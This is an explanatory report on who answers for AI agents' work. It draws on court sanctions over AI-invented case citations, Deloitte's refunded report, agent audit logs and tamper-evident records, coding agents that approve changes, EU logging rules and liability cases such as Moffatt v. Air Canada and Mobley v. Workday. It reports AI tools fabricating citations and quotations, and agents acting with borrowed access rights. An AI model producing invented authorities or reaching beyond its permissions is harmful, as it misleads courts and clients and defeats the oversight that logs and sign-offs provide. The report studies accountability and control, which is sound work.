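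The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. These rules require more of the signer than the certificate does. The version released with Linux 7.0 also has contributors credit the tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

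The Linux kernel's rule is a permissive result rule. An assistant may find a bug, reproduce it, write a fix, test it and prepare the change, as long as a person reviews and sends it. The assistant must also state what it could not test, because maintainers, the people who accept changes, were wasting time on unverified reports. That makes the contributor responsible for checking, instead of the maintainer. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where maintainers treated human accountability as non-negotiable and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Sasha Levin, the developer who offered to write up the rule, did not commit to enforcing it. Nobody can tell from a sign-off whether the contributor read the code.

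The table compares what each signer must have done with what is still possible after an agent has run the whole workflow.

| Signer | What the signer must have done | Possible if an agent ran the whole workflow? |
|---|---|---|
| US engineer sealing plans | Taken part from conception to completion, and made or supervised the engineering decisions | No, unless the engineer set the constraints and made decisions along the way |
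| Engagement partner on a US public-company audit | Supervised the team, directly or through others, and kept a file an outside auditor could follow | Perhaps, if staff directed the agent and the file shows what it did |
| US lawyer signing a court filing | Made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts | Yes, by checking each authority and factual claim before filing |
| Lawyer using AI for other client work | Understood the tool, kept control of strategy, and checked as much as the tool and task require | In part, but not if the agent settled the strategy |
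| Linux kernel contributor | Reviewed all AI-generated code, checked its licensing and taken responsibility | Yes, if a person reviews, signs and sends the change |

### Invented citations in court

Court filings offer the best evidence on what happens when signed work contains AI errors, because judges write their decisions down. The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, in New York in June 2023. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague who had not used it signed the filing without checking the cases, several of which did not exist. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

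Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, tracks such decisions in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. At the end of December 2025 it held 712, about 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). These counts don't show how often lawyers sign bad filings, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and more judges may now be looking for the problem.

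Many of these cases also have no professional signer. Among the 50 newest entries in a copy of the database from early May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers in private cases or similar work. The other four involved a prosecutor, two judges and an arbitrator. Courts evidently expect more of people with a licence. Most of the people representing themselves received a warning and none had to pay a penalty, while the database lists monetary penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the 18 lawyers.

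The lawyer usually bears most of the four burdens. Lawyers pay the penalty, sometimes jointly with their firm, and must answer when a judge orders them to explain why they shouldn't be sanctioned. One lawyer in New York blamed viruses and malware on his computer and still had to pay $1,500. The professional consequences can be worse than the financial penalty. In April the Alabama Supreme Court doubled the costs against a lawyer who had cited five invented cases, restricted their filings and referred the matter to the bar.

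A lawyer's error also hurts the client, even though Rule 11 protects clients from fines for their lawyers' legal arguments. The Oregon Court of Appeals struck out a whole brief because of invented material, which left the client without those arguments. The work of fixing such errors falls largely on people who didn't make them, such as opposing lawyers who search for cases that don't exist and courts that have to start again.

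Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge in one Georgia case as having relied on invented authorities, so a second professional with authority over the document did not stop the error. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026 and sent the case back. The sanctions included a six-month ban on appearing before the state Supreme Court.

The companies that make the tools bear almost none of this. The database names LexisNexis products and CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, as well as general chatbots. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in leading AI legal research tools. The makers weren't parties to these lawsuits, so the judges had no occasion to sanction them, and a lawyer who wants compensation would have to sue or rely on the contract.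 Some courts are making the signer's duty more explicit. UNC Law Library also describes a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report, dated July 4, 2025, cited books and articles that do not exist. It also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, as Fortune (2025) reported. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted journalists.

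Deloitte explained what happened in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to the use of AI to analyze computer code, but at the end of the project staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with its policies and had corrected some errors but missed others. No agent ran this project, and the tasks AI did at the end were small and of a kind people rarely check closely.

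Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive wrote in *Apology* (2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter. If staff reviewed the citations as required and missed the errors, the firm's process was too weak, but if they skipped the process, they bear more of the responsibility. The public documents don't show which happened.

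The government got back A$97,587 of a A$440,000 contract, or about 22 percent, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a party press release about a Senate hearing. The refund matches the final instalment, which the department had demanded back. The department still paid for most of a report that Deloitte says reached the right conclusions. According to a footer on Deloitte's letters, an approved scheme limits the firm's liability.

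Deloitte had to do most of the explaining, and it did so imperfectly. It told the finance department that its client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause of the errors. The client released letters in which it replied that nobody had mentioned generative AI and told Deloitte to correct the record. Government officials also had to answer senators' questions about work they had not done.

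The public record shows no sanction against any individual. The chief executive wrote that "appropriate actions" were under way inside the firm, and a finance official called the conduct "troubling" but not unethical. The names of Deloitte's partners are blacked out in the released letters. An engineer's seal would have identified the person responsible on the document itself, and a licensing board could have opened a case. No such licence is at stake in an advisory report, so any further consequences depend on the contract and the firm.

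Deloitte also had to correct the report. The academics who found the errors had done part of the checking unpaid. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review, and the government published a corrected version in October 2025. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a note that another corrected version replaced it on February 3, 2026.

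### Whether signatures still work at volume

The case for signatures is that they settle in advance who will answer for an error. Amazon and its employees could disagree publicly about whether the Kiro agent or an engineer caused the December outage. A judge who finds a citation to a nonexistent case doesn't need to work out why the model invented it, because the lawyer vouched for it. Unlike the finance manager, the signer also has a reason to check the work, since the loss would be personal and public. Signatures make it official to blame the nearest person, but that person isn't necessarily a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because looking up a case takes minutes and a lawyer who doesn't do it had plenty of control.

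The opposing worry is that signing becomes a formality as agents produce more work. In *AI Is Taking Action. No One Is Accountable* (2026), Hron, the chief technology officer of Thomson Reuters, writes, "Execution shifts to the system. Responsibility still sits with the human." His company sells tools meant to close that gap, but the description is accurate. None of the rules above limits how many documents one person may sign in a day. An engineer with ten sets of agent-made plans to seal by Friday is likely to end up doing the ritual review that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

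The invented citations and the Deloitte report are weaker evidence for this worry than they first appear. Someone could have checked the references in a brief or report in an afternoon, so these cases show that a signature doesn't guarantee a check even when there is time for one. The evidence that people check less carefully as volume grows comes mainly from the studies of software reviewers and permission requests, where the people involved had no licence to lose. Nobody seems to have tested whether the risk of losing one would have made them more careful.

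Control rules offer some protection, because an engineer who has to take part in the design can't take on unlimited projects. They also give up much of the speed that makes agents attractive, which is Stephens's complaint. Another option is to sign for less. The finance manager cannot truthfully vouch for 400 invoices a day, but could sign a statement that they had properly checked the 60 largest and another 60 chosen at random. If errors are spread evenly, the random checks would turn up about three bad invoices a week, enough to estimate the agent's error rate on the unchecked payments. The company would still pay some duplicates, but the manager's statement would be true.

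## What agent logs record and what they leave out

When the head of finance asks why the company paid an invoice twice, the finance manager can describe only what they saw on the screen and what they clicked. The rest has to come from the audit log, a stored record of who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives who help decide how their firms govern AI, and 76 percent rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in demand for audit trails.

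### What a useful log holds

An ordinary accounting system might record only that a certain user paid an invoice on a certain date. That was often enough when a clerk chose the steps, because someone could ask the clerk for the other details. When an agent chooses the steps, the log has to record the details a clerk would have remembered.

A log should identify the agent by its product name and by the versions of its model and instructions, because the provider may update the model between two payments and the deployer may rewrite the instructions. It should also record the person or agent that delegated the task and the permissions in force at that moment, which someone may have changed since. The governance staff whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted logs to include those permissions and the method the agent used to prove its identity to other systems.

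The log also records the inputs the agent read, each tool call with the exact values sent, and whatever the tool returned. For an approval, the log should name the approver and keep a copy of the screen they saw, because that was probably the only information they had. Every entry needs a timestamp, ideally from a single clock, since the clocks on two machines can easily differ by enough to reverse the order of events a second apart.

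A log can include every event and still lack the details needed to explain an error. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring *action coverage*, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, separately from *record fidelity*, the share of required fields that someone can recover for each action. If the invoice agent's log recorded that a search took place but left out the invoice number, coverage would be complete, yet nobody could find the cause of the duplicate.

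Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues point out that comparing a rule with a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. Suppose the company requires the agent to search past payments for the exact invoice number before it pays. If the log never stores that number, the company can't tell whether the agent followed the rule for any of the 400 invoices a day, however many other events the log records.

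### The duplicate payment in a log

If the company's log did hold all of this, the entries for the duplicate might look like the following (the supplier and figures are invented, like the rest of the case).

| Time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Finance manager, by standing instruction | Delegates "pay every valid invoice on time" to the invoice agent. The entry lists the agent's versions and its permissions: read invoices, orders and past payments, and send payments after approval |
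| 09:14:05 | Invoice agent | Reads invoice 20417 from Harlow Paper for $8,600, and the matching order |
| 09:14:09 | Invoice agent | Searches past payments for invoice 20471 |
| 09:14:10 | Payments archive | Returns no results |
| 09:14:12 | Invoice agent | Marks the invoice "not yet paid" and proposes payment |
| 11:32:40 | Approval screen | Displays the supplier, the amount, the matching order and "not yet paid" |
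| 11:33:31 | Finance manager | Approves |
| 11:33:32 | Payment system | Sends $8,600 |

The payments archive shows that the company paid invoice 20417 nine days earlier. The agent missed that payment because it swapped two digits in its search, so the error started in the tool call. The log also rules out two other explanations, that the agent lacked permission to read the archive and that the archive held the first payment under the wrong supplier or number. The manager can use the copy of the screen to show that it displayed "not yet paid" but not the search behind that result.

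That makes the error much easier to explain and repair. The employee who configured the agent now knows to have the software copy the invoice number into the search instead of letting the model retype it.

The log does not show why the model swapped the digits. Running the agent again may not reproduce the mistake, since a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Some of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees prefer *decision traces*, which include the reasoning text a model writes as it works. One comment in the paper describes them as a "gold-mine" for finding faults. A trace might show the agent writing the wrong number before it searched. But the reasoning text is also model output, and it may not reflect what caused the mistake.

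The log also doesn't show how carefully the manager checked the invoice. It was on the screen for 51 seconds, which the manager may have spent comparing the amount with the order or answering the phone. The log has no entry for controls that nobody built, such as a rule blocking payments that match an earlier one. The head of finance has to judge whether someone should have written that rule, and who bears the loss depends on contracts and law.

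A record of permissions would also help in real disputes. Amazon blamed its December outage on a misconfigured role but has not said who misconfigured it. A log of changes to the role would show who made them and when.

### Delegation chains

A delegation chain is the sequence of grants of authority from a person, through one or more agents, to an action. The chain in the table is short because the manager delegated to one agent, which searched the archive itself. If the invoice agent had handed the search to a second agent that specializes in looking up records, the archive's log would show a request from that second agent. Unless each log entry links to the entry for the step that caused it, an investigator might see a failed search and have no way to connect it to the manager's instruction or to the payment.

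For each link in the chain of delegation, the log needs to show who granted authority to whom, for what task, with what limits and until when. Recording all of this is difficult. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a tool that intercepts an agent's calls to other tools and decides whether to allow them, block them or ask a person. They report that it records which agent made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation before that.

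It is harder to trace who did what when an agent uses a person's access rights. Elsayed and Jones found that company agents usually run with the rights of the person who created them. In that case, the archive might list the employee who configured the invoice agent as the person who ran the search, even though that employee was doing something else. Sharing an agent can also extend those rights to other people. One interviewee in healthcare described a colleague who is allowed to see patient records, creates an agent and shares it with someone who isn't. That person can then see the records through the agent.

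Chains also often cross company boundaries, so the full record may not exist in any one place. The deployer may have records of the approval, the provider of the model's steps, and the bank of the payment. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records as an unsolved problem.

They have also tested a way to recover some information when the logs are missing. Each agent's text carries a hidden statistical pattern that someone with the right key can use to work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 percent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, a measure of correct attribution fell below 25 percent, although the other methods they tried scored less than 5 percent. The method could help with a report that several agents wrote together, but it would be little use for the duplicate payment, where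 the evidence is a search and a money transfer.

### Tamper evidence, and entries that were never made

The employee who configured the invoice agent may also administer its log, and has a reason to want the failed search to disappear. A log that anyone might have edited is weak evidence in a dispute about blame. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change entries without detection.
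- Level 1: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing cryptographic ties them together.
- Level 2: each entry includes a *hash* of the one before it. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. If someone corrected the mistyped invoice number afterward, the next entry's hash would no longer match.
- Level 3: the system also signs the entries digitally, so that an outsider can verify them without relying on the company that kept them.

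A person who controls an unsigned log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. Signing the log makes such changes detectable, but only if that person cannot use the signing key. If the company holds the key, its auditor still has to trust whoever has access to it.

Tamper evidence protects existing log entries but doesn't help with actions that never reached the log, such as a payment an employee makes directly on the bank's website. The fix is to control access to the money as well as the record. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a design in which only one component holds the credentials to make changes, and it must get a receipt from the recording system before it acts. No payment can then go out unrecorded unless someone leaks those credentials or keeps a second set.

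Neither delay nor storage looks like a serious obstacle. Aegis, which signs its records, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call. Rhodes and Kang's prototype compressed a typical run of eight events, the same number as in the table, to about 1.1 kilobytes. At 400 invoices per working day, six months of records would take up about 55 megabytes. Also storing the documents and tool responses the agent read could multiply that by 10 or 100, which is still only a few gigabytes.

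### What four coding agents leave behind

The invented log is more complete than the logs described in some leading products' documentation. Farrag and Saber archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, to find out what a later investigator could learn about work by GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The archive contains documentation for the four tools, 18 policy documents from seven providers, and pages about the controls on GitHub, where many software teams keep their code.

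One study divided software work into nine events, from assigning a task to putting the finished change into use. For each event, it looked for statements on five dimensions (authority, execution, verification, consequence and record). These included whether the software forces a check and whether the terms make the provider or the user answerable. GitHub Copilot was the only tool whose documentation covered every dimension that applied at each event.

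| Event | Record that remains with GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|
| Task assignment | The assignment |
| Plan approval | The plan, visible in the agent's session |
| Writing the change | A signed change, linked to the session log |
| Opening a pull request | The pull request |
| Running automated checks | Only the run itself |
| Review | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approval | An entry that someone submitted a review |
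| Merging the change | An entry that someone merged it |
| Deployment | An approval for the live system |

Providers' terms generally make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces. The records show that somebody acted, but across all 36 combinations of tool and event, Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show a user had checked the output.

GitHub's audit log, for example, records that a person submitted a review, but not whether the review approved the change or only commented on it, or what the reviewer examined. A developer can click "approve" without opening the code and still leave an entry. If a project doesn't require approvals, a developer can also read every line and merge the change without submitting a review, which leaves no sign that anyone read it.

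GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could tell from the published record who endorsed a change. That seems too strong, because a pull request's page normally still shows who approved it, which is how Yu and colleagues could count approvals over seven months. But the page doesn't show what the approver checked either.

### An agent that approves

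In August 2026, Cursor's documentation described a tool that classifies each proposed change by risk and can approve it if the risk is below a maximum set by the customer. The tool withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported problems that need a person, and Cursor states that the tool does not replace a full code review. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions.

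A finance department might let its invoice agent approve its own payments below $500. Somebody chose that limit, perhaps a year ago, but nobody looked at the individual invoice.

Older software also approves changes automatically, for instance when an update comes from a known source and its tests have passed. Farrag and Saber argue that Cursor's product differs because it judges the content of a change before approving it. They found nothing in the documented record that distinguishes such an approval from a person's. GitHub's log has a field that marks an agent's actions, but no page they collected states whether it would apply to these approvals. Cursor's automations can also run under the account of the person who configured them. On September 1, GitHub announced a similar approval option for its own AI reviewer, which is off unless an administrator turns it on.

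The tools also differ in whose name they put on ordinary work. Copilot's changes list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. When Claude Code replies to a reviewer, the reply appears under the human user's account, and only a label in the text identifies the agent. Claude Code normally credits the model on changes it writes, but users can switch that off. An investigator who compares two projects by author name could therefore attribute the same kind of work to a person in one and to an agent in the other.

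Two records of the same event can conflict. For example, under some settings, a change that Cursor's merging tool treats as merged may appear on GitHub as closed without a merge.

### How far to trust the documentation study

Farrag and Saber studied the tools' documentation rather than the tools in use, so they may have missed records that a vendor doesn't describe or that a careful team writes itself. They chose the four tools for their prominence and left out others, including OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Kiro. Much of the argument about agents that approve relies on a single Cursor page, though GitHub's announcement now provides a second example.

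Farrag and Saber's claims about what vendor documentation omits deserve the most caution. They made eight specific claims that some vendor's documentation never describes a certain control or record, then had them tested by fresh readings of the documents. Five were wrong, and one of the other three needed a qualification. Their central finding, that nothing records whether the user checked, was not one of the eight, and the later readings confirmed it. But it is the same kind of claim, and they suggest weighing it against that failure rate.

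Other parts of the study were more reliable. Without seeing the original answers, a second person classified the mechanisms that force a check and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Both disagreements concerned a GitHub rule that was missing from the archive because the page had failed to download.

Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who examined 717 agent-written pull requests from real projects by hand. Of the accepted requests, 5.5 percent showed no visible interaction, and of the rejected ones, 33.1 percent had no observable reason for the rejection. These figures cover only the traces people left, so they don't measure how much care people took.

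### What stronger records would prove

Rhodes and Kang want a log that a program can check from start to finish. Before the agent starts, the company writes a machine-readable permit, which Rhodes and Kang call a contract. It names the person or organization the agent acts for, the actions the agent may take, the policy that applies and the dates when the permit is valid. The agent can only propose actions. A separate gateway allows or refuses each one and signs its decision. The component with the credentials then carries out the allowed actions.

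Afterward, a validator checks that the permit was valid, that the gateway allowed every action within its limits, and that nothing took effect after a refusal. It also checks that nobody has altered the entries and that the recorded inputs and software versions match their stored codes. If everything passes, the system issues a certificate.

In tests on a single computer, this added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, an increase of 66 percent for a very short task and 4.4 percent for a batch of 50 tasks. The validator rejected every faked record in 10,000 attempts of each type, including records in which an action had bypassed the gateway. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this result follows from the design and does not show that the system is secure against a stolen signing key. They work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the prototype.

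The duplicate payment would receive a certificate because the manager approved it, and the permit let the agent send payments the manager approved. Rhodes and Kang say that a valid proof shows only that the agent stayed within its permit, and that a permit can authorize harmful actions. A better permit might require the number in the search to match the number on the invoice exactly. The gateway would then have refused the payment, but whoever wrote the permit would have had to foresee this mistake.

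Other schemes identify the agent and whom it acts for. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) uses *decentralized identifiers*, which an agent can use a secret key to prove it controls, and *verifiable credentials*, which are claims signed by an issuer. In the invoice case, the company could issue its agent a credential stating that it may pay suppliers on the company's behalf until the end of the year. The bank could check the signature and the date before accepting a payment.

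A credential of this kind proves that somebody granted authority to whoever holds the key, but not that the same model is still running behind it. Ramil and colleagues therefore add a fingerprint of the model and a record of how the agent normally behaves, to detect when someone swaps in a different model. Their last layer ties each agent to a responsible human through a grant of authority that expires. This makes it hard for that person to deny delegating the task, but signing a grant doesn't by itself make them legally liable for everything the agent then does. According to Nian and colleagues, a similar proposal by South and colleagues for signed delegation tokens covers only the moment of authorization, not what the agent does next.

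In tests by Nian and colleagues, Aegis stopped all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. But their evidence comes from tools they built, and they haven't fully audited a deployed system. They also don't say how high a company's coverage or fidelity score needs to be.

None of these schemes shows that a person understood the work. If the manager approves with a personal digital key, the signature proves that someone with the key approved that invoice, but it doesn't explain the 51 seconds. The company could require a typed reason for each approval, though Farrag and Saber describe the objection that a mandatory record of checking would be evidence of compliance rather than judgment, and after a few hundred invoices most of the reasons would probably read the same. Planting duplicate invoices would give better evidence, but of the manager's checking over a week rather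 than of this payment.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article does not require them to show who delegated a task, which permissions applied or who approved the result.

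Logging requirements are stricter for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last requirement comes closest to recording a human check, but it identifies the people who verified the result without showing what they did.

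Article 19, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26, in the wording on activeMind.legal, gives deployers the same duty. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law. Since an agent often runs on the provider's servers, a deployer may control only part of its log and would be wise to arrange access to the rest before anything goes wrong.

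These duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A system already in use before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

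Many agents will never fall under these rules. Paying suppliers isn't on the Annex III list, and Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk. Even where the rules do apply, six months may be too short a time to keep logs. When an auditor reviews the accounts in January, the log of a duplicate payment from March could have been gone since September.

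Companies that do have to comply need more than a full log, because Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to competent people. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It argues that the evidence has to include a named reviewer with the authority to decide and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

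### What logging costs the people in the log

A log detailed enough to explain an agent's error also contains a lot of personal information. The agent's inputs may include customers' letters, colleagues' emails and suppliers' bank details. Under European data protection law, organizations should collect no more of this information than they need, and Nian and colleagues accept that full audit records can conflict with this. They suggest redaction, restricted access and storing hashes in place of content, but they don't show which of these would leave a log good enough for an audit.

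Rhodes and Kang's design stores the documents an agent read separately from the chain of log entries, which holds only their hashes. A company could therefore delete a supplier's letter on request without breaking the chain. But nobody could replay that part of the agent's work afterward, because a replay needs the original input.

The log also monitors staff by recording how long the manager looked at each invoice, how often they rejected one, and when they took a break. Companies need some of these figures to find out whether approval has become a formality, but they can also use them in performance reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties, deployers must tell affected workers and their representatives when they use a high-risk system in the workplace. An invoice agent would not trigger that duty, so whether the manager learns what the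 log contains may depend on other laws or on the employer.

An incomplete log can also lead an investigator to blame the manager. The workload left only 54 seconds for each invoice, but an investigator would see that only if the log also recorded how many were waiting. Without that number, the 51 seconds look careless next to the three minutes that a proper check takes. Adding the length of the queue to each approval would take almost no effort, and it would give the head of finance a reason to look at the workload before judging the manager.

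## What contracts, courts and statutes assign

A perfect log of the duplicate payment would not decide who bears the $8,600 loss. The company's best claim is against the supplier, since the law in most countries lets someone who has paid by mistake ask for the money back. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the company has to turn to the provider, within the limits of their contract, or to the manager, within the limits of employment law. An outsider harmed by an agent usually has no contract to rely on, and depends on tort law (the law of compensation for harm) or on a statute.

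### The provider's terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject, such as who owns the output and who is liable for it.

The providers' terms generally give users whatever rights the provider has in the output and make them responsible for ensuring that it works and is legal. Under OpenAI's terms, users "own the Output" and "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub makes users fully responsible for Copilot's suggestions.

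Some terms already cover agents. Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include "software manipulation" and "system interactions", and users accept the risk of both those actions and the text. Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behavior as an extension of the user's intent, so users are responsible for the result however much the agent decided by itself. Treude thinks this made sense when the model was a sophisticated autocomplete but fits less well when an agent plans and deploys changes with little supervision.

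An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, can shift more of the cost to the user. Replit's terms require users to cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform, and Cursor and JetBrains have narrower versions. OpenAI also indemnifies business customers against some claims about its output, but not for beta products or when the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

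Anthropic's consumer terms also cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid. If the provider of the invoice agent used a similar cap and the company had paid it $2,400, the company could recover at most $2,400 of the $8,600. The cap would apply even if the company proved that the provider was at fault for the mistyped invoice number.

A fair argument for such terms is that the customer chooses the agent's permissions, and the provider can't know whether the customer will connect it to a test folder or to the company's bank account. The argument is weaker for the mistyped number, because the customer had no way to fix the model. Treude's sample consists of published standard terms, some for consumers, but a large company can often negotiate a higher cap. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce some one-sided clauses, particularly against consumers.

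### Why the employer pays for the manager's mistake

The company could try to recover the $8,600 from the finance manager, but employers rarely do this. When an employee harms someone in the course of their work, the employer normally has to pay, even if it did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, controls how staff do it, and can insure against their mistakes. The employee can be personally liable too, but an injured person has little reason to pursue somebody who probably can't pay.

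Some laws also protect employees from their own employers. California's Labor Code generally makes employers cover losses that employees incur as a direct consequence of doing their jobs. A manager there who approved a bad payment in good faith would probably not have to pay for it.

None of this protects the manager's job. Most US employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them over one mistake, or without giving a reason, unless the real reason is unlawful. Many other countries require a fair reason and a fair procedure for dismissal, and a tribunal there might ask how much time the manager had for each invoice.

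*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to human principals, the people they act for. An employer usually isn't liable for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job for a private errand, which lawyers call a frolic. The comparison with employees is imperfect here because an AI agent has no private errands, but it can depart far from its instructions, and a company might want to argue that it had left its job at that point. *Acting with AI* (2026) lists deviation from an assigned task among the facts that matter in tort law, along with control, authorization, reliance and foreseeability.

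### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried an argument of this kind and lost in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the discount after booking. Airline staff later said Air Canada did not allow this, and Moffatt brought a small claim.

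Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a passage that Low (2024) highlighted for a lawyers' mailing list in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Air Canada may never have put it that way, since Rivers noted that it had not explained its position. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

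*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care, although it still could not blame the chatbot. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information rather than carrying out tasks. Still, Moffatt did not have to find out who had built or configured the chatbot.

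### Suing the provider: Mobley v. Workday

Moffatt sued the deployer, but job applicants in a federal lawsuit in California are suing the provider, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening software and that all of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it.

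In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the United States District Court for the Northern District of California let the central claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* proceed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning, a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so the alleged agent is Workday, not its software. Lin found it plausible that Workday was an agent because its customers had allegedly handed over a traditional task of employers, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She saw nothing in the statutes that treats delegation to an automated system differently from delegation to a person.

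Workday relied on a 1993 appeals decision, Miller v. Maxwell's, which held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these laws. The appeals court reasoned that an employer who has paid damages for an employee's discrimination will quickly correct the employee. Lin did not think this applied to a vendor that its customers do not tightly control. Her point matters for AI agents generally, because a company has much less control over a provider than over its own staff.

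Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who didn't know about it could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. But she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because he had not alleged enough to support it.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Judge Lin refused in June 2026 to dismiss most of the newer claims, including one that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their work history. Workday denies the claims and says its tools make no hiring decisions.

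The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in a November 10 filing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also argued that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

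Workday's second argument resembles the terms Treude studied, which leave responsibility with the customer. Applicants never agreed to those terms, so the contract between provider and deployer can't take away their claims. It can still affect who pays in the end if one company has promised to indemnify the other.

| Who has lost money | Whom they can turn to | What usually limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
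| Deployer that paid twice | The supplier | Whether the supplier can still repay |
| Deployer | The provider | Disclaimers and a liability cap |
| Employer | The employee who made the mistake | Employment law, and the employee's savings |
| Injured outsider | The deployer | Proof of carelessness or another breach of the law |
| Injured outsider | The provider | The same proof, and a close enough link between the provider and the harm |
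| Provider that has paid an outsider | The deployer | Whether the contract includes an indemnity |

### California's AB 316

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the provider and the deployer, and on its face it also covers an employee who used the system.

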